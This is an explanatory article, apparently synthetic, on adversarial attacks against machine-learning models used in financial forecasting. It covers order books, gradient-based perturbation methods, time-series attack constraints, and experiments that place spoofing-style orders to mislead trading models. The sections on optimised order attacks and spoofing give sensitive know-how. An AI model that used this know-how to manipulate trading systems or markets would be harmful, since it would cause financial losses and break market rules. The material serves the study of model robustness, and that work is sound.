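# Adversarial attacks on machine learning models used in financial forecasting

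## How financial forecasting models work and what an adversarial example is

A financial forecasting model is a computer program that uses market data, text or both to predict an asset's price, return or next direction of movement. Trading firms and investment funds use these models to decide when to buy and sell, and in the fastest markets no person reviews individual decisions. An adversarial attack on a forecasting model is a deliberate, usually small change to its input that produces a wrong forecast or one the attacker chose. Some people who can influence a market model's inputs also make or lose money when its forecast changes.

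### From market data to an order

*Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021) describes a layout that most automated trading systems follow. Software prepares the raw data, a model makes a prediction, and a strategy turns the prediction into a trade. The system in the paper's experiments starts from one-minute price bars, each of which records a share's opening, highest, lowest and closing price in that minute and the number of shares traded. The software groups 25 consecutive bars into five blocks of five minutes and calculates each block's average price, how much the price varied, and the slope of the closing prices. The slopes, the variation and the returns between blocks, together with two entries for the last minute and the last hour, give 17 numbers, called features. A neural network uses these features to predict whether the price will rise or fall over the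 next five minutes, and the strategy then buys, sells or holds.

Models that forecast over seconds usually read the order book, which is an exchange's list of unfilled buy and sell orders, by price and number of shares. A limit order names the worst price its owner will accept, and it waits in the book if nobody will yet trade at that price. A market order trades at once at the best price available. A very small book, with invented numbers, might look like this:

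| Side | Price (dollars) | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 10.04 | 500 |
| Sell | 10.03 | 300 |
| Sell (best ask) | 10.02 | 200 |
| Buy (best bid) | 10.00 | 400 |
| Buy | 9.99 | 300 |
| Buy | 9.98 | 300 |

The spread is the gap between the best ask and the best bid, here 0.02. The mid-price is the midpoint between them, here 10.01. *UQ-LOB* (Edward Manoharan, Baltakys and colleagues, 2026) describes the mid-price as the standard valuation of an asset at a given instant. A market order to buy 300 shares would take all 200 at 10.02 and another 100 at 10.03, so the best ask would rise to 10.03, a change called the order's price impact.

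Researchers feed the book to models in several forms. A common snapshot lists the price and volume at ten levels on each side, or 40 numbers, and one widely used network takes 100 snapshots at a time. *Event History Over Scale* (Schaurecker, Strand and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the 128 most recent messages to the exchange, each a new order, a cancellation or a trade. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2021) reduces each snapshot to one number, the average of all listed prices weighted by the shares waiting at each. That average is 10.012 for the book above. An extra order to buy 500 shares at 9.98 would lower it to about 10.006 without any trade or any change in the mid-price. The models in that paper take 60 seconds of this average, sampled every hundredth of a second (6,000 values), and forecast ten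 seconds ahead.

A sentiment model scores a headline or tweet as good or bad news for an asset, and the forecasting model uses that score as one more feature. In a trading agent, a language model reads market data and news and issues the buy, sell or hold orders itself.

Many of these models predict a class, such as "up" or "down", rather than a price, so their developers have to define each class. Schaurecker and colleagues average the last ten sampled mid-prices, average another ten that end some steps in the future, and take the difference. If the difference is larger than half the typical absolute change, its sign determines whether the label is "up" or "down". Otherwise the label is "flat". Two price moves just either side of the threshold therefore get different labels, although a trader would hardly notice the difference between them.

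The last stage is the trading rule. Every trade incurs fees and often executes at a slightly worse price than expected, so a sensible rule ignores weak forecasts. Edward Manoharan and colleagues divide the size of the predicted move by the model's estimate of its own uncertainty and keep only the forecasts with the highest ratios. On cryptocurrency data, keeping the top 10% raised their accuracy score for up and down moves by 0.11 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker changes a forecast but it falls below the cut-off, no trade follows. Above the cut-off, there may be little to stop the trade. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, that model outputs often trigger further automated steps with few openings for human oversight.

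### How small the forecasting edge is

Goldblum and colleagues built deliberately simple models that chose among three classes and were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They say that even profitable models typically beat such baselines by only a few percentage points.

In *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025) found that a strong conventional model forecasting daily share returns predicted the direction of US stocks correctly about 51% of the time, and its squared errors were no smaller than those of a naive forecast. Yet a portfolio that bought the stocks the model ranked highest and sold short those it ranked lowest returned 42% to 47% a year before trading costs. A slight advantage adds up over thousands of small bets, but trading costs can easily erase it. With trading costs of 0.40%, every configuration in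 their cost tables had a negative risk-adjusted return.

Scores are higher over very short horizons. On Bank of America shares, Schaurecker and colleagues' best model scored 0.735 at a horizon of roughly five seconds and 0.393 at ten times that horizon. The score averages performance over the three classes, and always answering "flat" earns about 0.22. The labels also used a threshold computed from the whole test period, so a live system might not achieve the same scores. Nehemya and colleagues report 65.6% to 68.3% accuracy on a two-way forecast five minutes ahead, but their weekly test sets held only 200 samples each, so it would be unwise to treat that accuracy as typical.

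*Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) argues that finite samples keep even the best estimators from recovering the true signal, so the usual tests understate how predictable markets are. But what matters to an attacker is the model in use. If a model choosing among three outcomes is right 36% of the time, and its stated probabilities match how often it is right, it will usually give the three nearly equal probabilities. A small change to its input may then be enough to change its prediction.

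### Adversarial examples and perturbations

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a model gives a wrong or attacker-chosen output. The change is called a perturbation. The term comes from image classification, where Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made a network label photographs "ostrich" by altering them too slightly for people to notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a much faster way to create such examples and a simple explanation of why they work. The weakness persists, as the title of a recent theoretical paper, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), indicates.

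An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the output the attacker chose, such as "price will rise". The distinction matters more in trading than in most image experiments, because an attacker who has bought shares gains nothing from a forecast that is too low.

Both kinds are optimisation problems. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the correct label, $\theta$ for the model's internal parameters and $\delta$ for the perturbation. The loss $J$ is the number that training tries to make small: it is low when the model gives label $y$ a high probability and high when it does not. The untargeted attacker looks for

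$$\max_{\delta}\; J(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The condition on the right limits the change in each input to at most $\epsilon$. A targeted attacker replaces $y$ with the desired label and minimises the loss. Szegedy and colleagues instead searched for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label. Size can also be measured in other ways. Nehemya and colleagues limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and Goldblum and colleagues limit the money an attacker would need to place the orders.

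Solving the problem exactly is hard for a neural network. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a shortcut, the fast gradient sign method. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x J$, tells the attacker how the loss would respond to a tiny increase in each input. The method keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every input by the full allowance in the direction that raises the loss:

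$$\delta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The cost is one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training performs at every step.

### A worked example

The method is easiest to follow on a linear forecaster, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Suppose a positive score means "up" and a negative score means "down", the weights are 2, 1 and −3, and the attacker can change each input by at most 0.02. To push the score down, the attacker lowers the two inputs with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight.

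| Input | Weight | Original value | Altered value | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Second | 1 | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Third | −3 | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| **Score** | | | | **0.09 (up)** | **−0.03 (down)** |

The score changes by −0.02 × (2 + 1 + 3) = −0.12, which more than cancels the original 0.09. An allowance just above 0.015 would have been enough. Random changes of the same size are much less dangerous, because of the eight ways to move three inputs up or down by 0.02, only the one in the table turns this forecast from "up" to "down". In the other seven, the contributions partly or wholly cancel, or they raise the score.

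That gap between deliberate and random changes widens as inputs are added. If a linear model has $n$ inputs and its weights have average magnitude $m$, the gradient-sign perturbation shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. In this example, that is 0.02 × 2 × 3 = 0.12, as before. Random shifts mostly offset one another, and with weights of equal magnitude their combined effect is typically about $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$. The deliberate perturbation is then stronger by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 6 for a snapshot of 40 numbers and about 77 for a series of 6,000. This explains how a tiny, well-chosen change can alter the output of a model that ordinary noise barely affects. However, a model with more inputs may have smaller weights, which reduces the absolute effect, and a market attacker can rarely move thousands of inputs independently.

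Goodfellow and colleagues tested the gradient-sign method on a linear model, a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Moving each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For a linear model, the method finds the most damaging perturbation within the set limit.

### From one step to many

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly around any given input. The evidence is mixed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the path from an ordinary image to its adversarial version and found that it crosses many separate linear regions, which contradicts the assumption that the slope stays constant along the way. The fast method still works on many networks, so the linear account is a useful guide to building attacks even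 where it doesn't fully explain why they work.

If the slope changes along the way, it pays to check it more than once. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, apply the gradient-sign step repeatedly with a small step size $\alpha$ and recompute the gradient each time:

$$x_{k+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x_k + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_k, y)\big)\Big),\qquad x_0 = x .$$

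Clipping moves any input that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to the limit. For a targeted attack, the plus sign becomes a minus and the target label replaces $y$. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats this procedure as a form of projected gradient descent, which is now its usual name.

Kurakin and colleagues compared the two methods on 50,000 photographs. Even at the smallest limit, which let each pixel change by at most 2 units on a scale from 0 to 255, the one-step method cut the classifier's accuracy by half. The iterated method fooled the classifier more often at small and moderate limits, with finer changes that left the picture recognisable. The extra steps would not help against the linear forecaster above, because its gradient has the same direction everywhere.

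### What the attacker has to know

All these formulas use the gradient, which an attacker needs the model's parameters to compute. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the attacker has minimal knowledge or none and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as how the system computes its features but not the model's parameters. Black-box attackers who can query a model often succeed with fewer than a thousand queries, but a fund is unlikely to let strangers query its model.

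Alternatively, the attacker can train a surrogate model on similar data and attack it with full knowledge, hoping that the result will also work on the real target. This success against a different model is called transfer, and it can be inconsistent. In Szegedy and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, adversarial examples built for one small network caused errors in a slightly larger one in 6.6% of cases, while examples built for the larger network caused errors in the smaller one in 20.3%. Examples built for a heavily constrained linear classifier caused errors in both networks nearly half the time, but their perturbations were more than twice as large.

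Knowledge of the model does not help much if the attacker lacks the input. A photograph stays the same while someone computes a perturbation for it, but a price series has moved on. One answer is a universal perturbation, a single perturbation computed in advance that works on many inputs, including inputs not yet seen. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that such perturbations exist for image classifiers and that they also carry over between networks. To build a targeted one, the attacker collects past inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and looks for one $\delta$ that brings them all towards the target label $y_t$:

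$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\sum_i J(\theta,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_t).$$

Nehemya and colleagues include past inputs already in the target class so that the perturbation does not push them out of it.

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that change the output as intended, but they disagree about which attempts to count. Nehemya and colleagues report the share of all test inputs that receive the target forecast after the attack, including those that already had it. Goldblum and colleagues count only inputs that the model had classified correctly and that were outside the target class. If a model already forecasts "up" for half of its inputs, an attack that targets "up" but changes nothing scores 50% by the first measure and 0% by the second.

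## How attacking a market forecast differs from attacking an image classifier

In a typical image experiment, the attacker starts with a finished photograph and its correct label, changes the pixels too slightly for anyone to notice, and submits the result to the classifier. The classifier's output does not change what the photograph shows. None of these conditions holds reliably in a market, so the methods and success rates from image research carry over only partly.

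### Prices keep arriving

A model that reads a price feed receives its input piece by piece. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes the resulting trade-off. An attacker can observe only data that have already arrived and change only data that have not, so waiting gives the attacker more information but leaves less of the input to change. The basic attack of Goldblum and colleagues ignores this limit by optimising over a full 60 seconds of order-book data at once, so the orders it adds in the first second depend on what other traders did in the last.

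An attacker targeting a market forecast also can't go back and change a decision after the data has passed. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (2021) studies an attacker who must make a small number of successful attacks on a long stream of data, deciding whether to attack each item as it arrives. This resembles the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates one by one and must hire or reject each on the spot. An attacker who doesn't know the target model can only estimate how good the current opportunity is.

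An attacker can choose when to act. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi, 2023) gives the example of waiting until a trading algorithm is about to recommend a purchase or sale. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) describes a selective attack tested on household electricity data. The attack stored only recent data and intervened in fewer than 10% of time steps, yet raised the prediction error by up to 2.42 times. It is meant to intervene when the model is confident, but it actually does so when the model's prediction interval is unusually wide, which normally means the model is uncertain. The error was also measured only at the attacked steps, so part of the increase may come from choosing moments that were hard to forecast anyway.

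### One price appears in many inputs

Most forecasting models read a sliding window of recent data. With a 25-minute window, each one-minute price appears in 25 successive inputs, first as the newest value and finally as the oldest. An attacker who alters the feed can choose that price only once, because the recipient then has it on record.

Suppose a linear forecaster weights the last three one-minute prices by −2, −1 and 3, from oldest to newest, and a higher score means a stronger "up" forecast. An attacker who wants "up" can change each price by at most 1 cent. If the inputs shared no prices, like separate images, the attacker would raise the newest price and lower the other two each time, adding 0.01 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.06 to every score. The table shows the 10:03 price in three forecasts.

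| Time of forecast | Prices in the input | Weight on the 10:03 price | Best change to the 10:03 price | Score gain if each input can differ | Score gain with one value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:03 | 10:01, 10:02, 10:03 | 3 | +1 cent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10:04 | 10:02, 10:03, 10:04 | −1 | −1 cent | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 10:05 | 10:03, 10:04, 10:05 | −2 | −1 cent | 0.06 | 0.00 |

In the last column, the attacker lowers the 10:01 and 10:02 prices by a cent and raises every price from 10:03 onwards by a cent. By 10:05, all three prices in the window are a cent too high. The model's weights add up to zero, so it responds only to differences between prices, and the attack no longer has any effect. To change the forecast again, the attacker would have to lower some prices and accept weaker forecasts in the meantime.

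Kumar and colleagues distinguish an attacker who can alter each item once from a stronger one who can alter it again in every window. The stronger attacker needs access to the place where the software assembles the model's input, which control of the feed alone does not provide. *Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025) describes malware in the prediction software that would provide this access.

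Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, argue that existing attacks on forecasting models overlook this restriction. They require a single change $p_t$ for each time step $t$, shared by every window that contains it. If $v_t$ is the true value and $L$ is the window length, the perturbation of the window starting at step $n$ must be

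$$\delta_n=(p_n,\,p_{n+1},\,\dots,\,p_{n+L-1}),\qquad |p_t|\le\epsilon\,|v_t| .$$

To find these changes, their method adds up the gradients from all the windows that contain a time step:

$$g_t=\sum_{i\,:\,t\,\in\,\text{window } i}\nabla_{v_t}J(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).$$

It then moves $p_t$ a small step in the direction given by the sign of the accumulated gradients, and repeats this ten times. In the three-minute example, the gradients of the score with respect to the 10:03 price are 3, −1 and −2. They sum to zero, so the method would not move that price.

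Su and colleagues tested the method on electricity-transformer, electricity-consumption and road-traffic data, with four neural networks that read 96 time steps and forecast the next 96. The attack could change each value by up to 10%. For comparison, they made older attacks consistent by picking one of the conflicting changes at random for each time step. The table gives the average rise in mean squared error.

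| Data | Best older attack, white-box | New method, white-box | Best older attack, transfer | New method, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 6.4% | 10.9% | 4.3% | 6.5% |
| Electricity use | 8.4% | 25.7% | 4.4% | 8.0% |
| Road traffic | 3.1% | 9.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

One network, whose error rose by 55.6%, accounts for much of the 25.7%.

They also tested the older attacks on one network with the traffic data, letting them give each window its own values. Seven gradient-based attacks then raised the error by 60% to 105%, compared with 15% for the new method under the consistency rule. When the fast gradient sign method had to follow the rule, the increase it caused fell from 86% to 3.8%, although the rule was enforced by picking changes at random, which is a crude method. Tests that treat overlapping windows as separate images can therefore greatly exaggerate what someone attacking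 the feed could do.

Even the 15% is probably an overestimate, because the method uses true future values. With these window lengths, the change at one time step depends on data up to 191 steps later. None of the data were financial, either. A universal perturbation doesn't require knowing the future, but it still has to fit the overlapping windows. Nehemya and colleagues added theirs to separately sampled 25-minute windows. If an attacker repeated such a pattern on a continuous feed, it would line up with the model's window only once every 25 minutes.

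### The correct answer lies in the future

An untargeted attack on an image classifier maximises the model's loss on the correct label, which anyone can identify by looking at the image. In a market forecast, the correct label is a future price. An attacker who knew that price could profit by trading on it and would have little need to fool a model.

An attacker can instead push the model away from its current forecast. But the new forecast may be right, and an attacker who wants "up" would be pushing the model away from every forecast that was already "up".

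A better substitute is an output that the attacker chooses without reference to the future. Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, developed attacks on models that output a probability distribution for each future value, and tested them on stock trading and electricity consumption. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) states the objective as

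$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\eta}\;\big\|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\chi(Y_1,\dots,Y_\tau)\big]-t_{\text{adv}}\big\|_2^2 .$$

Here $Y_1,\dots,Y_\tau$ are the future values that the model predicts from the altered input, $\chi$ is a quantity calculated from them, such as the price of an option, and $t_{\text{adv}}$ is the value the attacker wants. The formula does not include the true future price.

An attack described as "targeted" may still require knowing the future value. *Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a targeted attack on forecasting models, but each target is the true future value plus 10% of its magnitude. A real attacker could not calculate that target, but could calculate the current price plus 10%.

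### What counts as a small change

Attacks on image classifiers usually limit pixel changes as a proxy for what people can see. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) argues that imperceptibility is poorly defined for tables of numbers and may not matter there, and that the main limit should be the attacker's cost.

When researchers attack a forecast by altering prices, they usually limit the change to a percentage, but the limits vary widely. On a $100 share, Nehemya and colleagues would allow a change of 0.02% of the price, or 2 cents. Luszczynski would allow 2% of the share's median price, or about $2, and Su and colleagues would allow 10%, or $10. A 2-cent error might pass as a routine fault in the data, but a one-minute price that is wrong by $10 would stand out against its neighbours. Price series also have far fewer values than photographs,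 so an attacker has fewer places to hide a change.

For attacks that use orders, Goldblum and colleagues consider three measures:

- Cost is the change in the value of the attacker's cash and shares over the attack.
- Capital required is the total value of all the orders.
- Relative size is the attacker's share of the volume in the order book.

An order far from the best price may never trade and so cost nothing, but it still ties up capital and other traders can see it. Order sizes also come in whole shares, which makes fine adjustments difficult when a share is expensive and trades thinly. For this reason, the attacks hardly worked on Nvidia, which was then about $180 a share.

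*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) defines a stealthy attack as one that does not raise the alarm rate of the forecaster's detector. By that definition, a large change in a volatile hour might count as stealthy even if a smaller one in a quiet hour would not. An attacker also has to consider whether a pattern of orders would reveal to regulators the intention to cancel them, because spoofing is illegal in the United States even when the orders are small.

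### A forecast can move the price

*Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of forecasts that influence their own outcomes, notes that machine learning usually assumes predictions can't affect the process that generates the data. Market forecasts do affect it, because they lead to trades that move prices. The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that any authoritative economic forecast would invalidate itself. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, argued that an accurate forecast is still possible in principle, because if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, some forecast will equal the outcome it causes.

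The feedback can run in either direction. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) describes how traders who exploit a regularity remove it. If many of them expect a rise tomorrow, their purchases raise the price today. *Performative Market Making* (2025) models a price that drifts towards the valuation of a widely used model. With $S_t$ for the mid-price, $r_t$ for that valuation and $\kappa$ for the strength of the pull, the equation is

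$$dS_t=\kappa\,(r_t-S_t)\,dt+\sigma\,dW_t ,$$

where the last term is random noise. Suppose an attacker raises the valuation by 10 cents and holds it there, and $\kappa$ is 0.1 per minute. After ten minutes, the price would on average be $10\,(1-e^{-1})\approx 6.3$ cents higher than without the attack. The value of $\kappa$ here is invented, and for a single small fund it may be close to zero.

A false "up" forecast could cause enough buying to raise the price, and the forecast would then pass an accuracy test. A backtest would not show this effect, because recorded prices do not respond to new trades.

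### Choosing a measure of success

Image researchers often report how far an attack reduces accuracy. This works when a classifier starts at 95%, but the three-class price models of Goldblum and colleagues start only 1 to 4 points above guessing. If an attacker forces one of them to forecast "up" every time, it will still be right whenever the price rises, which is about a third of the time. The attack therefore lowers accuracy by at most about 4 points, even though the attacker controls every forecast. A fall that small may be detectable with the study's 10,000 test inputs, where the standard error is about 0.5 points, but with 200 inputs the standard error would be about 3.3 points and the fall could easily be chance.

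If an attack pushes a weak three-class model's accuracy far below chance, it usually means that the attack used the future label. Suppose such a model is right 36% of the time and an attacker who does not know the future changes every forecast. One of the other two classes is correct in the remaining 64% of cases, so switching to one of them will be right about 32% of the time. The untargeted attack of Goldblum and colleagues reduced one model's accuracy from 36.6% to about 7%, which was possible because the attack had the correct label and stopped once the forecast was wrong. The same inference fails for stronger models. If a two-class model is right 66% of the time, reversing every forecast gives 34% accuracy without any knowledge of the future.

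Luszczynski demonstrates a different weakness of forecast error on a neural network that reads 100 days of share prices and forecasts the next 20. The attacks had access to the model's parameters and could change each daily price by up to 2% of the share's median price. One attack maximised the error. Two others were designed to make the forecast slope upwards, with the slope measured either between its first and last points or by a line of best fit.

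| Attack | Mean absolute error | Slope between end points | Slope of best-fit line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 0.034 | 0.022 |
| Maximise error | 3.38 | 0.035 | 0.024 |
| Raise end-point slope | 2.26 | 0.068 | 0.028 |
| Raise best-fit slope | 2.49 | 0.054 | 0.050 |

The attack that caused the largest error barely changed the trend. The end-point attack increased the error by only 5% but doubled the slope between the end points. It raised the best-fit slope by only a quarter, so its value to an attacker would depend on how the victim reads the forecast. The experiment did not simulate any trades.

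Targeted success comes closer to what an attacker wants, but it counts every changed forecast equally. A fund might buy 1,000 shares whenever its model forecasts a rise of more than 5 cents. Raising the forecast from 10 cents to 40 may add a large error, but the fund would have bought anyway. Raising it from 4 cents to 6 triggers a purchase, and if the price then falls by 3 cents, the fund loses $30 before fees.

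That trading loss is the right measure for a fund assessing its own risk, if it compares the same strategy with and without the attack and includes trading costs. The attacker's profit can be different. An attacker with no position in the share gains nothing from the fund's $30 loss. One who sells shares to the fund at a slightly better price can profit even if the price later rises and the fund profits too. For evaluating the model alone, the targeted success rate among inputs that were not already in the target class is more informative than accuracy or average error.

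### Noisy training data offer little protection

Market data are full of random fluctuations, and models trained on them partly ignore small random changes, but small changes designed to mislead them can still do so. In the tests by Nehemya and colleagues, random perturbations changed 16% to 18% of individual forecasts, but changes in the two directions largely cancelled, so the share of "up" forecasts moved by no more than 2 percentage points on average. Universal perturbations of the same size pushed that share above 92%. In the experiments of Goldblum and colleagues, random orders also did little damage, even with budgets far above those of the optimised attacks.

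Random errors mostly cancel, as with the linear forecaster earlier, while an attacker's changes all push the score the same way. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) finds that, for one linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, random noise must be at least 15 times larger than an adversarial perturbation to have the same effect. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extend the square-root rule for linear models to nonlinear ones. With $d$ inputs, random noise must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the answer, provided the boundary between classes is not too sharply curved near the input.

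They also consider an attacker who can choose the best perturbation only within $m$ randomly selected directions. This attacker needs a perturbation about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the minimum size. For a series of 6,000 values, an attacker with 60 such directions would need about 10 times the minimum, compared with 77 times for random noise. Partial control of the input can therefore be much more dangerous than noise. However, the directions open to a market attacker are not random, so the actual factor could be higher or lower.

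## Attacks made by placing orders

Anyone with a trading account can change an order book. A new order appears almost at once in the exchange's data feed, and every model that reads the feed receives it. An attacker can therefore change a model's input without access to the victim's computers, but has to risk money and can only place orders that the exchange accepts.

### Spoofing

Human traders were deceiving each other by placing orders before anyone studied adversarial examples. Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, to create a false impression of supply or demand. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020), in *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets*, model an investor who wants to sell a holding and adds a large number of buy orders to get a better price. They explain that other traders may interpret the added orders as a shift in the balance between buyers and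 sellers, so the price rises. The investor then sells at the higher price and cancels the buy orders.

If the price rises by 1 cent and the investor sells 5,000 shares, the gain is $50. But if other traders sell into the false buy orders first, the investor ends up with more shares. The investor also risks a fine, and in the model spoofs less as the fine increases.

A spoofer has to guess how others will interpret the order book. Goldblum and colleagues describe spoofing orders as adversarial perturbations designed by hand, and tested whether an optimisation method could find better ones.

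### What one order does to the input

The models in their experiments receive only the share-weighted average price of each snapshot. Suppose the book holds 1,000 shares to buy at $9.00 and 1,000 to sell at $9.01. The average is $9.005. If someone offers another 500 shares at $9.01, it becomes

$$\frac{1000\times 9.00+1500\times 9.01}{2500}=9.006 .$$

Traders would usually take the extra supply from the new order as a sign that the price may fall, yet the average rises. Another common average, which weights the best bid by the shares on the sell side and the best ask by the shares on the buy side, would fall from $9.005 to $9.004. A model trained on the first average can still learn what usually follows a rise, but an attacker can't tell from the side of an order alone which way the forecast will move.

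In general, if the book holds $N$ shares with average price $A$, an order for $q$ shares at price $p$ changes the average by

$$\Delta A=\frac{q\,(p-A)}{N+q} .$$

The effect grows with the distance between the order's price and the average. In the example, 500 shares offered at 9.10 would raise the average by 1.9 cents, 19 times the effect of the same order at 9.01. Distant orders are also the least likely to trade, so this feature is unusually convenient for an attacker to manipulate. The attacker in the study could add shares only at the ten best prices on each side, which kept the average between the lowest and highest of those prices.

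The models' labels come from the same average ten seconds later, so a large order could change the "price" the model is meant to predict even if no trade takes place. The experiments keep the label from the recorded data, even if the attacker's orders would still be in the book ten seconds later.

### Carrying orders forward through the book

A limit order stays in the book until it trades or its owner cancels it, so Goldblum and colleagues wrote a function that adds the attacker's shares to every later snapshot that lists the order's price. The function stops at the first trade at that price and treats the attacker's order as filled.

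The data list prices by their rank in the order book, but an order has a fixed price in dollars, so its rank changes when the best price changes. The table shows this for a hypothetical order to sell 500 shares at $9.02.

| Snapshot | Best ask (dollars) | Rank of 9.02 among sell prices | What happens at 9.02 | Attacker's shares counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.01 | Second | Attacker offers 500 shares | 500 |
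| 2 | 9.01 | Second | Nothing | 500 |
| 3 | 9.02 | First | Nothing | 500 |
| 4 | 9.02 | First | Another trader buys 100 shares | 0 |

The function has to be differentiable because the attack depends on calculating how a small change in an early order would affect the forecast at the end of the minute. Commercial backtesting software doesn't provide that information, so the researchers built their own simple simulation.

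### Searching for harmful orders

Let $a$ be the list of orders, $p_x(a)$ the shares they add to each snapshot of the book $x$, and $A$ the weighted average. The untargeted attack looks for

$$\max_a\; J\big(\theta,\;A(x+p_x(a)),\;y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(a)\le c ,$$

where $C(a)$ is the total value of the orders and the limit $c$ is 100,000 dollars. The search repeatedly moves the orders along the gradient of the loss:

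$$a_{k+1}=a_k+\alpha_k\,\nabla_a J .$$

The step size $\alpha_k$ is random. Standard projected gradient descent starts from a random point within the size limit and returns to the limit whenever a step exceeds it. With a limit on capital, however, there is no natural way to choose the starting point and no single nearest point to return to. The search ends when the model gives a wrong forecast, when the orders exceed the capital limit, or after 200 steps.

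The attack converts each order's size to whole shares by adding 0.95 and rounding down, so 0.80 becomes 1 share and 0.03 becomes none. Almost any order that the gradient favours therefore becomes at least one share.

### Results on Ford, General Electric and Nvidia

The data cover the first hour of each trading day on Nasdaq in September and October 2019. For each company, the researchers used 16 days for training and four for testing. They trained a linear model, a neural network with four hidden layers, and an LSTM, a network that reads a series in order and keeps a memory of earlier values.

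The table compares the optimised attack with random orders worth more than $2 million. Capital is the average value of the orders in the optimised attack, and the last column gives the proportion of shares in the book that come from the attacker's orders.

| Company | Model | Accuracy change, random orders (points) | Accuracy change, attack (points) | Capital for attack | Share of book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
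| Ford | Linear | −0.27 | −18.00 | $26,808 | 0.4% |
| Ford | Multilayer | −3.44 | −29.34 | $24,055 | 0.4% |
| Ford | LSTM | −0.86 | −14.64 | $10,340 | under 0.1% |
| General Electric | Linear | −1.38 | −16.88 | $34,513 | 0.6% |
| General Electric | Multilayer | −3.22 | −27.00 | $23,853 | 0.4% |
| General Electric | LSTM | −2.64 | −15.06 | $12,580 | under 0.1% |
| Nvidia | Linear | +3.32 | −5.17 | $53,805 | 2.5% |
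| Nvidia | Multilayer | −1.30 | −8.09 | $49,556 | 2.4% |
| Nvidia | LSTM | −1.23 | −1.55 | $5,327 | under 0.1% |

About $24,000 of well-chosen orders in Ford stock did more than eight times as much damage to the multilayer network as $2 million of random ones. The multilayer networks were more accurate than the linear models on all three stocks, but they lost more accuracy under attack.

The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. The 10,000 test inputs are one-minute windows drawn at random from four hours of trading, which contain only 240 separate minutes. The windows overlap heavily, so the uncertainty must be larger than the half-point standard error the paper gives. This uncertainty may explain why random orders appear to improve one of the Nvidia models by 3.32 points, but it can't plausibly explain a loss of 29 points.

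Nvidia was hard to attack mainly because orders had to be in whole shares. With $24,000, an attacker could order 133 Nvidia shares, compared with about 2,670 Ford shares at $9, and Nvidia had roughly a fifth of Ford's trading volume. Rounding to whole shares therefore spoiled the perturbation computed from the gradient. A search designed for whole numbers might do better, so the result is only weak evidence that expensive shares are safe.

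### An attack computed in advance

These attacks use the correct label, the whole minute of data and the model's parameters. Goldblum and colleagues call this "entirely unrealistic" and treat the experiments as a test of how sensitive the models are. To study a more realistic threat, they computed a targeted universal perturbation, here a fixed sequence of orders. The sequence specifies each order's time and distance from the best price, so the attacker can apply it without knowing what the price will be. They penalized orders that were large relative to the book.

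They built one such sequence on the linear model and another on the multilayer network, then tested each against all three Ford models.

| Model attacked | Fooled by orders built on the linear model | Fooled by orders built on the multilayer network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.90% |
| Multilayer | 23.75% | 36.10% |
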